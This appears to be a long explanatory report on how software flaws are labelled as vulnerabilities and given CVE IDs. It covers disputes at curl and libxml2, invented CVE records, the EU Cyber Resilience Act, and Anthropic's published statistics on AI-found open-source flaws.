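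- The computer has to find an address for that name. The internet's normal naming system, DNS, doesn't allow such names, so somebody has to add the name to a file on the computer, or the network has to use something other than DNS.
- The address has to lead to an impostor's server that holds a matching wildcard certificate.

The last condition alone makes the bug much less useful to an attacker. Anyone with a valid certificate for *.example.com can already pose as www.example.com, so the bug gives them one extra name that almost nobody uses.

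MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons in February, and they sent a link to the original report and discussion. MITRE asked again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time they sent almost the same answer and the same link.

On 24 June, MITRE, acting as Top-Level Root, ruled that the flaw would not get a CVE ID. It quoted the maintainers' explanation that an attack "requires a local attacker with privileges", agreed with it, and called the decision final. The maintainers had fixed the bug before the dispute began, and the ruling came 134 days after the dispute reached curl.

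The outcome looks right, but the stated reason is a little too simple. Stenberg mentions that names with a leading dot might occur in internal networks that don't use DNS. There, an attacker might not need privileges on the victim's computer. But they would still need the certificate and a way to get the victim to connect to their server, so this exception hardly makes the flaw more dangerous.

Stenberg's post argues mainly that the risk was "lower than low", too small to justify a CVE. MITRE's letter relies instead on the privileges that the attacker needs, which is the familiar question of what an attacker already controls. The difference matters for later cases because the letter doesn't say that a CNA may refuse an ID when a vulnerability is real but very minor.

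MITRE writes that disputes over refusals are common when a CNA uses a "bug bar", assigning IDs only above a certain level of risk. curl's maintainers have such a bar, and by November they were raising it. If somebody disputed one of the 36 findings the maintainers called just a bug, the June ruling would help them only if the attack also required privileges on the victim's machine.

AI played no obvious part in the disagreement. When someone on a social network asked whether the maintainers had previously closed the report as AI slop, Stenberg, posting as bagder, said no. The maintainers just didn't think the circumstances justified a CVE.

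### A vendor that lost its case

Another dispute over a refusal had the opposite outcome. A researcher had reported a flaw to a vendor that was also a CNA, and the vendor did not consider it a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher and opened a dispute with MITRE. The CVE Board (2026) discussed the case on 7 January, but its minutes do not name the organizations.

MITRE put the two CNAs in touch. They disagreed at first about whether there was a vulnerability and asked for more time to work with the researcher and the maintainer of the open-source software. The second CNA eventually published the CVE record. A vendor's right to decide first therefore doesn't let it permanently block an ID.

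The minutes also show confusion about the 72-hour deadline in the assignment rules. The Board said the 72 hours should start only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. That is hard to reconcile with the rules, which send a publicly known flaw to a Root if the CNA does not respond within 72 hours, because a CNA that never replies has not determined anything. A finder should therefore ask the CNA for a dated written decision, since both readings depend on knowing when it decided.

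Participants complained that CNAs and Roots handle disputes in long email threads, which make it hard to follow a case's status and history. MITRE's repeated questions to curl fit that description, although Stenberg's post doesn't include MITRE's reason for repeating them. Several participants wanted a shared system for tracking disputes, but the Board agreed that software could not settle what counts as a vulnerability.

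### A critical rating for the "ip" package

People argued over labels before the surge of AI reports. JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability* (2026) uses the "ip" package, a small library that helps JavaScript programs handle internet addresses, as an example of how heated these arguments can get. CVE-2023-42282, which covers the package, appeared in February 2024.

The library has a function that checks whether an address is public or private. The address 127.0.0.1 always means the computer itself, so it is private, but people can also write it in unusual ways, such as 0x7f.1. The function classified that version as public.

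This could be dangerous on a website that fetches pages for its visitors. If the site relies on the function to block private addresses, a visitor could enter 0x7f.1 and reach services that only the site's own server should be able to access. The NVD rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.8.

Fedor Indutny, who maintained the package, accepted that the function had a bug but doubted that it had much effect on security. Indutny had not written the function for security checks and questioned how a stranger's input would reach it in a real program. The rating nevertheless triggered warnings for developers whose projects included the package, and some of them contacted Indutny. In June 2024 Indutny made the project's GitHub page read-only. GitHub then reduced the severity in its own advisory to low.

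Both ratings are understandable. The 9.8 fits programs that use the function to block unauthorized access, but many programs never use it that way, and a low rating suits them. The mistake was applying the worst-case score to everyone who had installed the library.

The CVE dispute procedure did not change the rating. Indutny objected to the score rather than to the claim that a bug existed, and the warnings developers saw came from an advisory database that GitHub controls. A maintainer in the same position should first find out which database the alarming score comes from and write to whoever runs it, because lowering the rating in one database does not change it in the others.

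### CVEs for invented flaws

In August 2026 JFrog, which sells software security tools, found that 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository described invented flaws. Those 54 had still reached the NVD.

Only a CNA can publish a CVE record, so at least one must have let these through. The rules for publication contain several checks, but an invented flaw can pass all of them:

| Check | What it requires | How an invented flaw can pass |
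|---|---|---|
| Request to MITRE as CNA of last resort | The affected product, the type of flaw and a good-faith belief that it is valid | The finder fills in a plausible form, and may even believe it |
| Evidence | A CNA should have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability | A detailed description or untested code looks like evidence |
| Public reference | A public page must contain information about the specific flaw | The finder publishes the page |
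| Notice to the supplier | A CNA should try to notify the supplier, but a CNA of last resort may skip this | Nobody who knows the code sees the report |
| Entry in the NVD | A published CVE record | NIST lists the flaw without testing it |

No rule requires someone other than the finder to reproduce the flaw in the real product. The public reference may not be independent support either, because the same person can write both the claim and the page that backs it up. A single repository of technical descriptions can therefore supply references for dozens of records.

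This is partly deliberate. The CVE Board had already discussed the growing number of poor or unconfirmed reports, including AI-assisted findings, and noted that "CVE remains attestation based", meaning the program largely relies on what people state about a flaw. This lets it cover thousands of small products that no CNA has the staff to test. MITRE promises to look for reasonable evidence only "to the extent practical".

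The system worked better when a convincing report took effort to write. An AI model can now produce a description, a severity estimate and code that appears to demonstrate the flaw, all without running the affected program. In CNCF's examples, the code attacks an imitation of the program, which someone who only reads the code may not notice.

Even without AI, CNAs sometimes miss obvious problems. The study in SecurityBrief US cites CVEs for DVWA, a web application that its developers made insecure on purpose so that students could practise attacking it. The current rules forbid IDs for deliberate flaws in teaching software. A CNA could have caught that mistake by reading the project's description, but it would need to look more closely at the code to catch an invented flaw in ordinary software.

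Rejection is the right outcome for an invented flaw. A "disputed" tag would leave the record published and suggest that informed people disagree about the flaw. Under the rules, a CNA may reject a published record if there was no vulnerability, but it must explain why. Rejection is optional, though, so if the CNA won't cooperate, whoever discovers the error may need to open a dispute for each ID.

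The procedure was not designed to handle errors in bulk. According to Beardsley's figures, CNAs later rejected 103 published CVEs from 2025, with or without a dispute tag. Rejecting JFrog's 54, all from a single repository, would add more than half that number. A rejection also does not undo work that users have already done, such as looking for a patch that could not exist.

MITRE planned three improvements for the second half of 2026: a way to verify that a request comes from the supplier, a form that asks for better data at the start, and tools to help sort claims. The first should speed up genuine requests from suppliers but would not test claims from anyone else. The other two could help if the form asks for the exact version tested and the test output. Someone would still have to check the answers, since an AI model can invent test output too.

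### Which mistakes are easier to correct

A CNA can refuse an ID for a real vulnerability or publish a record for a false one. The dispute procedure corrects wrongful refusals more easily than false records, because the finder usually wants to contest the refusal and already has the evidence. The assignment rules also help the finder, since a Root has to review a refusal if the flaw is public, and a CNA in doubt should assign an ID.

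Nobody has a comparable reason to look for false records. The records are public, so anyone could dispute one, but they would first have to suspect it is wrong and then spend time proving it. Proving that a flaw doesn't exist can be harder than proving that one does, especially if the description is vague. Maintainers may not know about the record, and those who do may have more urgent work. In JFrog's case, an outside company did the checking.

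MITRE offers some evidence on the other side, saying that disputes about published records are more common than disputes during the decision about whether there is a vulnerability. But that comparison counts only complaints, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. People also have more to complain about when more records are published, and some disputes about published records concern details rather than whether the flaw exists.

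AI scanning could weaken the advantage that real vulnerabilities have in disputes over labels. A researcher who has spent weeks on one flaw may fight for it, as the finder of one curl flaw did for over four months. When an automated email reports 45 findings, nobody plays that role for each one. If curl's maintainers had misclassified one of the 36 findings they labeled ordinary bugs in November, someone at Anthropic or a reader of the public issues would have to notice and object.

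The two mistakes also harm different people. Wrongly refusing an ID harms the software's users, because their scanners have nothing to match and they may put off installing the fix. The finder loses some credit. The maintainer who, acting as the CNA, made the mistake may lose nothing unless an attack follows.

When a CNA publishes a false record, the maintainer has to answer questions about it and security teams have to investigate it. Each of them usually spends more time on it than the person who requested the ID. If security teams can't find a fixed version, some may replace software that had nothing wrong with it.

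The Board has discussed having records show whether anyone has validated a flaw, separately from whether anyone disputes it, which would help with false records. At present, a record without a "disputed" tag might describe a flaw that three teams have reproduced or one that nobody has tested. With a separate mark, a company could look for independent confirmation before it starts work on an emergency patch. CNAs would record whether the supplier or another named party had confirmed the flaw and leave the field blank if nobody had, so they would not have to test every report.

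## What each party gains from the label

The people who label a flaw and the people who dispute the label often have something to gain from the outcome. Some have explained their reasons publicly. For those who haven't, outsiders have inferred motives from who benefits, which is weaker evidence.

### Maintainers

Maintainers have more work if they call a flaw a vulnerability. At curl, somebody has to fix the code and also write an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick after that. The maintainers spend most of that time before they know which label fits, so calling the flaw "just a bug" mainly saves them from writing the advisory.

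Stenberg argues against trivial CVEs because of the work they create for other people. After every CVE, security teams all over the world check their copies of curl's code library and install updates, and the people who run the curl project never see that work. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg estimates that around thirty billion copies are in use. The estimate is rough, since a month earlier Stenberg had written "over twenty billion". If one copy in a million led somebody to spend ten minutes on a CVE for a flaw no attacker would ever use, people would spend 5,000 hours without protecting anyone.

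Much of this burden comes from how users respond to CVEs. A contract that requires a fix for every CVE creates work that a minor flaw doesn't justify. A more flexible contract would avoid that work without hiding the flaw. curl's maintainers can't change other people's contracts, but they can decide not to issue a CVE.

Posting as bagder, Stenberg also asked in *What would be the biggest downside* what the world would lose if low and medium flaws no longer got CVEs. One person replied that a flaw of little importance to curl may matter a lot to a system built on it, and that the system's owners can't judge this if nobody separates security bugs from the rest. Another pointed out that some flaws are rated low only because few people use the affected feature, although they are serious for those who do. A third disagreed, saying that organizations already get so many insignificant CVEs that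 they fix the important ones later.

The maintainers discussed dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because the CVE Program allows appeals. If curl refuses a CVE for a real vulnerability, Stenberg writes in a post alongside *Scrutinize our assessments*, "then someone else will do it". The maintainers can therefore save work only on flaws that an outside authority would also reject, like the certificate bug in the June dispute.

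*The CVE stigma* is an essay by a long-time open-source contributor who has seen some maintainers play down severity scores or argue that a bug isn't exploitable "when it clearly is". The writer thinks many maintainers regard a CVE as a mark of shame, but also mentions a more sympathetic motive, since a high-severity CVE can set off alerts in thousands of organizations and overwhelm a volunteer with support requests. The essay doesn't identify the projects, so readers can't check whether those maintainers were wrong about the flaws, let alone why.

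### libxml2's change of policy

Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, has both earned bounties for security flaws and handled reports of them. Apple, Google and Microsoft all use the library, which reads XML, a common format for structured data. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) describes how he had earlier funded work on the project with bounties for flaws in Google's Chrome browser and money from other Google programs. He stepped down temporarily in July 2021 because the returns from security research were falling.

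By May 2025 Wellnhofer was spending several hours a week on other people's security reports. On 7 May a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies filed three more. One of the open reports described a null-pointer crash, and its sender asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date but offered no patch. On 8 May Wellnhofer announced that libxml2 would treat security issues like any other bug, with reports made public immediately and fixed when someone had time.

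Wellnhofer's workload is a documented motive for the policy. Brockmeier infers that the company wanted a discovery to advertise its services, and he marks the inference with "apparently". Wellnhofer had gained from the vulnerability label as a finder and lost time to it as a maintainer, but this doesn't show that self-interest shaped the verdict on null-pointer crashes. Wellnhofer had already fixed about a hundred similar bugs, which is a good reason to think the next one probably isn't critical either.

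The new policy changed how libxml2 handled flaws but didn't stop them from getting CVE IDs. *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2* (Coopersmith, 2025) listed five of them on 16 June, including a use-after-free. Neither libxml2 nor its parent project, GNOME, was a CVE Numbering Authority, so another organization must have assigned the IDs.

Wellnhofer left later that year, and Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* quotes a notice on the project's page that libxml2 had known security issues and no maintainer. Volunteers have since taken over, but their notice, quoted in *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, still advises against using the library on untrusted data. If that advice were taken literally as a threat model, most flaws in libxml2 would count as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because an attacker normally needs to supply the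 data.

The new libxml2 maintainers included an out-of-bounds read and several missing overflow checks under the heading "Security" in their release notes for 1 September 2026. James (2026) passed these on to a security mailing list in *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4*, without any CVE IDs for scanners to match.

### Finders

A finder usually gains more from a vulnerability than from an ordinary bug, and more from a severe vulnerability than from a minor one. For example, curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between April 2019 and January 2026, an average of more than $1,100 each, with larger rewards for more severe ones.

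Stenberg explains why the project ended the bounty in another post on the same blog as *A third medal*. The maintainers had confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% in 2025. Many reports were AI slop. Stenberg also felt that some finders tried to "twist whatever they find into something horribly bad" and argued at length for their findings, but rarely helped to fix anything. The maintainers stopped paying in order to remove the incentive to make things up.

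Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of the problem, but the evidence is mixed. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports those projects received stayed mostly flat or fell slightly, while curl's rose sharply, so rewards alone can't explain why curl had so much more trouble.

The months after the bounty ended don't settle the matter either. Reports dropped substantially at first, but curl had left HackerOne at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. Reports had recovered by spring. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, a weekly email, Stenberg wrote that one now arrived every 20 hours on average, and that most were good. Nobody was paying for them, so some of these finders presumably wanted credit or a CVE to put on a CV, and others may have wanted to help.

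Finders also have reasons not to exaggerate. curl's maintainers ban and publicly ridicule people who submit AI slop, and they praised the finder of September's serious flaw by name. Bounties still have a purpose despite curl's experience. In the introduction to its Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union notes that flaws in widely used products can fetch high prices on the black market, and says manufacturers should be able to pay people who report flaws instead of selling them.

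### AI companies

An AI company can use a large number of vulnerabilities as evidence that its model is capable. If the company has restricted access to the model, the number also helps justify the restriction. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it first to selected companies so they could fix their worst problems before the public got the model.

Stenberg, an outsider, inferred from a single codebase that the hype was mostly marketing. Even if a company's labels help its marketing, that doesn't show it chose them for that reason, and a company also gives up revenue when it holds back a model that customers would pay for.

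The November batch gives some evidence against deliberate inflation. Anthropic could have called all 68 findings vulnerabilities to get the biggest possible total, but its scanner classed 23 as ordinary bugs and rated nearly all the rest low.

The maintainers still thought the scanner classified far too many bugs as vulnerabilities, but there is a technical explanation. Stenberg's October slides describe AI as great at finding bugs and "still weak at understanding security context". A model that lacks information about how people use curl can overrate a bug even when marketing has no influence on the result.

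The 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't analysed when Stenberg described the batch, could help distinguish between these explanations. If some turn out to be vulnerabilities, the scanner makes mistakes in both directions, as one would expect if it handles context poorly. If none do, its mistakes all favour the more impressive label. That still wouldn't prove a commercial motive, because a security tool's designers may prefer false alarms to missed vulnerabilities.

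Rejected reports also hurt an AI company, because it needs maintainers to read its findings. Stenberg has already said that curl may leave Anthropic's program if the findings stay this trivial.

### Commercial vendors

A vendor that publishes fewer CVEs may look more secure to a customer who compares totals. Browser makers have unusual control over their totals because they find many of the flaws in their products themselves, and no outside finder is waiting for a CVE ID for those flaws.

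Mozilla gives separate CVE IDs to flaws that outsiders report, but groups those found by its own staff into rollup CVEs. It says it publishes the rollups to be as transparent as possible, and that "some browsers do not create CVE identifiers for internally-discovered issues at all", but doesn't name those browsers.

Suppose a browser has ten flaws. If the browser is Firefox and an outside researcher reports them, it gets ten CVEs. If Mozilla's staff find them first, Firefox may get one. A browser from a company that doesn't assign CVEs to flaws found internally would get none. Users are equally safe once they install the fixes, but a customer who counts CVEs would choose the browser with none.

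Mozilla has stated its motive. The browser makers that haven't may like how a low total looks, or they may simply see little need to give each flaw a separate ID. Browsers usually update themselves and deliver all the fixes together, so separate IDs wouldn't change what most users do. The IDs would matter more to a company that tests updates before installing them and needs to know how urgent they are.

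Openness about flaws also has commercial value. Mozilla got a great deal of attention for announcing how many bugs it had fixed with Anthropic's model, and *The CVE stigma* argues that projects which handle CVEs openly should earn more trust. Openness earns that trust only if customers understand that a longer list of flaws can mean a more thorough search.

### Downstream users

Companies that run the software want few alerts but don't want to miss an important one. The severity rating can matter to them as much as the label. Curl had rated CVE-2024-11053 low, but CISA rated it critical based on a score of 9.1, according to heise online. Under deadlines like those of Determinate Systems, a supplier using curl's rating would have 90 days to fix the flaw, while one using CISA's would have 7.

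A company that scans its own code with AI has to sort the findings itself. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before any fixes. A company with a backlog like that would be glad if maintainers declined trivial CVEs in the components it uses. A company that relies on one of curl's rarer features has more to lose, because a declined flaw might affect it.

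### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Regulators want to know about dangerous flaws whatever the vendor calls them. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU, therefore has its own definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit (*CRA regulation*, 2024, Article 3). A flaw can meet this definition without a CVE ID.

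Most of the Act applies only from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must also report severe security incidents. A related regulation from the European Union (2026) counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" it.

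Suppose a company sells the thumbnail program and learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an attacker has used the malformed picture to shut down a customer's site. The company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It files all three through a website that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened on the day the reporting duty began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

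If a researcher with an AI scanner had found the same flaw and nobody had attacked it, the company would not have to report it. The Act's introduction says that flaws found in good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. A manufacturer may therefore have nothing to report even when AI scanners find many vulnerabilities that receive CVE IDs. Once it learns that a flaw has been attacked, it must report that flaw, even if everyone had dismissed it as a bug.

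A manufacturer can't escape this duty by refusing a CVE. But it gets to investigate whether an attacker really used a flaw in its product, and a company that wants to avoid the paperwork could be slow to conclude that one did. National authorities can impose fines, which should discourage such delays, though small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The Act is more lenient toward open-source stewards, which are organizations that support open-source projects over the long term. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Markovic gives 11 December 2027 as the start of their duty, and they are exempt from all fines.

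### Do labels simply follow interests?

A cynical reading is that each party picks the label that suits it. Finders do tend to rate their discoveries highly, and curl's maintainers have raised their threshold during a flood of reports.

curl's totals don't fit the simplest version of this claim. In June 2026 the overloaded maintainers published 18 vulnerabilities in one release, which *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* describes as a project record. Fourteen of them were low-severity and the other four medium, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The October release broke the record with 22, as Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, had announced. By the middle of November the maintainers had confirmed 81 for the year, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it. In its whole history up to May, the project had published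 188.

Maintainers who cared only about their workload would have called many of the low-severity flaws ordinary bugs. The maintainers may have accepted these flaws as vulnerabilities because somebody else would otherwise have assigned the CVEs. If so, the rules limited how much self-interest affected the labels.

The claim is also too easy to defend, because it explains opposite outcomes equally well and so predicts neither. A cynic can say that curl's maintainers issue few CVEs to save themselves paperwork, and that the Linux kernel's developers issue thousands to avoid having to judge each bug carefully.

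A narrower claim, that workload affects curl's borderline verdicts, is easier to test because it predicts something different from an honest change of standard.

| What to look at | If workload drives the label | If the standard has changed | What curl's record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and quiet periods | The maintainers are stricter when more reports are waiting | They are equally strict in both | They raised the bar gradually while reports kept pouring in |
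| Similar flaws | The label depends on how busy the week was | The label depends on whether the verdict came before or after the change | Nobody has published a comparison |
| After the flood ends | More flaws count as vulnerabilities again | The stricter standard remains | The flood has not ended |

On a Friday afternoon in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then withdrew the confirmation and called the flaw just a bug. The reversal looks suspicious at first. The weekly email that mentions it also describes the flood of reports, but gives no reason for the change. Stenberg may have been tired of writing advisories, or may have taken a second look and noticed that the attack wouldn't work.

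curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, so that they could rest. Comparing their verdicts before and after the break wouldn't show much about the effect of workload, because they expected reports to pile up in the meantime, so August wasn't a quiet month.

The jump in "just a bug" verdicts in the November batch can't settle the question, because it could have several causes. The standard was stricter, and the scanner reported findings unselectively. According to Stenberg's October slides, new findings also tend to be less serious, which would raise the share of these verdicts even if neither the standard nor the workload had any effect.

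curl's public records would support a better test. Somebody could mix older flaws that got a low-severity CVE with recent ones tagged "vuln:NONE", remove the dates and verdicts, and ask experienced reviewers to grade them all by one standard. If the rejected flaws turned out to be as serious as the older accepted ones, curl's standard would have changed. The tester could then check how many reports were waiting on the day of each verdict. If the maintainers had been stricter on the busiest days, even with equally serious flaws, workload would be the likely explanation.

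That result wouldn't show that the maintainers had been dishonest. Stenberg has said openly that the declined flaws don't hurt users and that the team can't keep up. Overwork may have led the maintainers to reconsider which flaws deserve a CVE, and their new answer may still be right. Users would learn more from whether anyone ever successfully attacks them through a flaw that curl classified as just a bug.

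## Counting AI-found vulnerabilities

By early November 2026, Anthropic's AI models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of them, and the work had led to 230 CVE records. The work therefore looks much larger when measured by suspected flaws than by CVE records.

### The stages on Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic (2026) publishes these figures on a dashboard, which it updated on 2 November. They cover a year of findings by Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The definitions below follow Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) and the dashboard's notes.

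| Stage | Count | What it counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone checks it | |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that one of six outside firms has checked | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Findings that the firms judged real | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed findings sent to maintainers | 31.0% of those confirmed |
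| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without the firms' review | 63.4% of all reports |
| Total reported | 5,087 | The two rows above, added together | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer has responded to | 71.5% of all reports |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings that maintainers have since fixed | 12.4% of all reports |
| CVE records | 230 | CVE IDs issued for any finding in the program's ledger | |
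| GHSAs | 503 | GitHub advisories issued for any finding in the ledger | |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 direct reports that skipped the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The stages are therefore not all subsets of the ones before them, even though the numbers mostly shrink from top to bottom. Anthropic had reported 1,862 of its 6,009 confirmed findings, or 31%. Dividing 5,087 by 6,009 gives 85%, which is too high because it counts the direct reports. The other 4,147 confirmed findings probably include duplicates, flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and real bugs that Anthropic hasn't had the capacity to report.

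Anthropic nevertheless writes at the top of the page that it has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities", and warns only further down that the direct reports may contain false positives. Direct reports have also tended to concern less severe problems. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update on its program for finding flaws in important software, put the number of direct reports at 1,129, of which the model had rated only 175 high or critical.

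Direct reports may become more common. Since October, projects that join OSS Scanner have received findings straight from the models. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) calls this route an "optional fast track". These totals exclude the 45 findings that curl's maintainers judged in November, which arrived three days after the dashboard's update.

A report counts as "acknowledged" if a maintainer answered it, even to say that it was wrong. "Patched" reports aren't a subset of "acknowledged" ones, because they include flaws fixed by maintainers who never answered.

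Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed findings, although patches take a long time to appear. A patch is good evidence that a bug exists, but not necessarily that the bug is a vulnerability.

The identifier count is the hardest to relate to the other rows. Anthropic counts identifiers whether or not a patch exists, which is one reason there are 733 identifiers but only 629 patches. One finding can also have both a CVE ID and a GHSA. In FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, three findings have four CVE IDs and three GHSAs, and each GHSA covers all three findings. Adding up the identifiers therefore gives seven for three findings. The total of 733 doesn't show how many findings have an identifier, only that many of the 5,087 reported findings don't.

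### The 94.2% true-positive rate

For each finding it reviews, a firm reproduces the problem, decides whether the bug is real and rates its severity. The "true positive rate" is Anthropic's term for the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to act on, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model.

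Suppose the firms review 100 findings about the thumbnail program and confirm that 94 are real. The program's author already knew about 20 of the 94, and another 40 work only for an attacker who already controls the computer. The author would count 34 new vulnerabilities, but the true-positive rate would still be 94%.

Anthropic includes these findings because it learns the maintainers' view only after they have read the report, often much later. That is a sensible way to measure the firms' results, but Anthropic also says the rate shows how often a finding was "a real vulnerability", which its own definition doesn't support. The rate is far more like the share of curl's November findings that were real defects (91%) than the share that curl's maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities (11%).

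The rate is also little evidence about the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. The share of all 37,966 candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are false, to 99%, if none are. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but nobody can find it by applying the 94.2% rate to every candidate, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, raised the same objection to a similar rate in May, saying it might describe only the best candidates.

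Anthropic has itself extrapolated from reviewed findings to unreviewed ones. By May, its model had rated 6,202 findings high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094, or 62.4%, were high or critical. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 and wrote that the model was "on track to have surfaced" nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities. The estimate is reasonable only if the other 4,450 findings were as likely to be high or critical as the reviewed ones.

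Reviewers are also falling behind again. When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) listed over 29,000 candidates, of which reviewers had checked about 6,000, or roughly one in five. Less than four weeks later, the dashboard showed about 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews, lowering the share reviewed to one in six.

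### Do the firms agree with Claude's severity ratings?

The dashboard compares the severity that Claude first gave each finding with the severity that an outside firm chose later. It covers 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
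| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude and the firms chose the same rating for 1,643 findings, or 88.0%. Much of this agreement comes from findings that both rated high. Rating every finding high without reading it would have matched the firms' ratings 65% of the time.

Agreement was much lower for findings Claude rated critical, the highest severity. The firms gave the same rating to only 170 of these 302 findings (56%). They rated most of the others high, one step lower, and 22 medium or low. Overall, Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower.

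An article that reported 302 critical flaws would therefore overstate the firms' total of 189 by 60%. An article that reported Claude's total for "critical or high" flaws would overstate the firms' total by only about 1%, because Claude put 1,430 findings in those two groups and the firms put 1,411.

The 88.0% probably doesn't apply to everything the firms reviewed. The firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude had rated critical or high belonged in one of those two groups. In May, that share was only 69% among findings that turned out to be real. Claude may have become better at rating severity since then, but the table leaves out most of the 6,009 confirmed findings, and its total is almost the same as the 1,862 findings that Anthropic reported after review. If Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, the table is less likely to include findings that the firms rated lower than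 Claude did. The firms may also have seen Claude's ratings before choosing their own.

The table doesn't include maintainers' own ratings, which the available evidence suggests would lower the agreement considerably. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked in September at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

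Echo reached a similar result with a smaller set of 27 findings from May that had CVE IDs. Claude Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and only one stayed critical after maintainers and independent scorers rated them. One of the eight was in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows. The model described an attacker who could manipulate other users' workflows. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, or low, because the attacker would first need control of an area that already held a privileged internal password or key.

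Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers often use their own rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. The firms take some of that context into account, and Anthropic says this is why their ratings tend to be lower. But maintainers usually publish a rating only with an advisory, so both comparisons leave out flaws that they fixed without one or haven't dealt with yet.

### What a hash in the ledger proves

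Anthropic can't publish details of unfixed flaws, so it keeps a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a formula calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work out the document from its hash.

The document for each finding includes the affected project, the exact version of the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings known at the time. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the document's hash and a date. Once the maintainer has the report, the ledger also shows the finding's status and severity ratings. When the waiting period for disclosure ends, Anthropic normally publishes the document. Anyone can then calculate its hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

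A match proves that the document existed, word for word, by the time the hash became public. Anthropic can't later add a flaw that someone else discovered and claim to have found it earlier, or quietly change the severity that Claude originally gave, because the edited document would no longer match the hash.

The date in the ledger is weaker evidence than the hash. It comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the hash. As of September, the ledger had received only two bulk updates, so some hashes may have appeared long after their dates. Outsiders can prove a finding's age only with a dated copy of the ledger from the time.

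A hash also can't show that a flaw is real, that it counts as a vulnerability, or that an AI system found it. If somebody hashed a description of an invented flaw in the thumbnail program, the hash would still match the description.

Anthropic used to publish a hash of a finding in its ledger once an outside firm had validated it, according to an earlier description of the ledger preserved in ThreatCluster's *Disclosure ledger*. The ledger now covers all findings that the company has reported or plans to report, including direct reports that no outside firm has reviewed, so its 7,349 entries cannot all be counted as confirmed flaws.

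The 7,349 hashes also include withdrawn findings and duplicates, because Anthropic never removes a hash from the list. In November it discovered that many findings it had reported were duplicates of one another and stopped counting the duplicates. Three of the dashboard's totals fell as a result, including the number of reports to maintainers, even though the maintainers had received the extra reports.

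### The 271 bugs in Firefox 150

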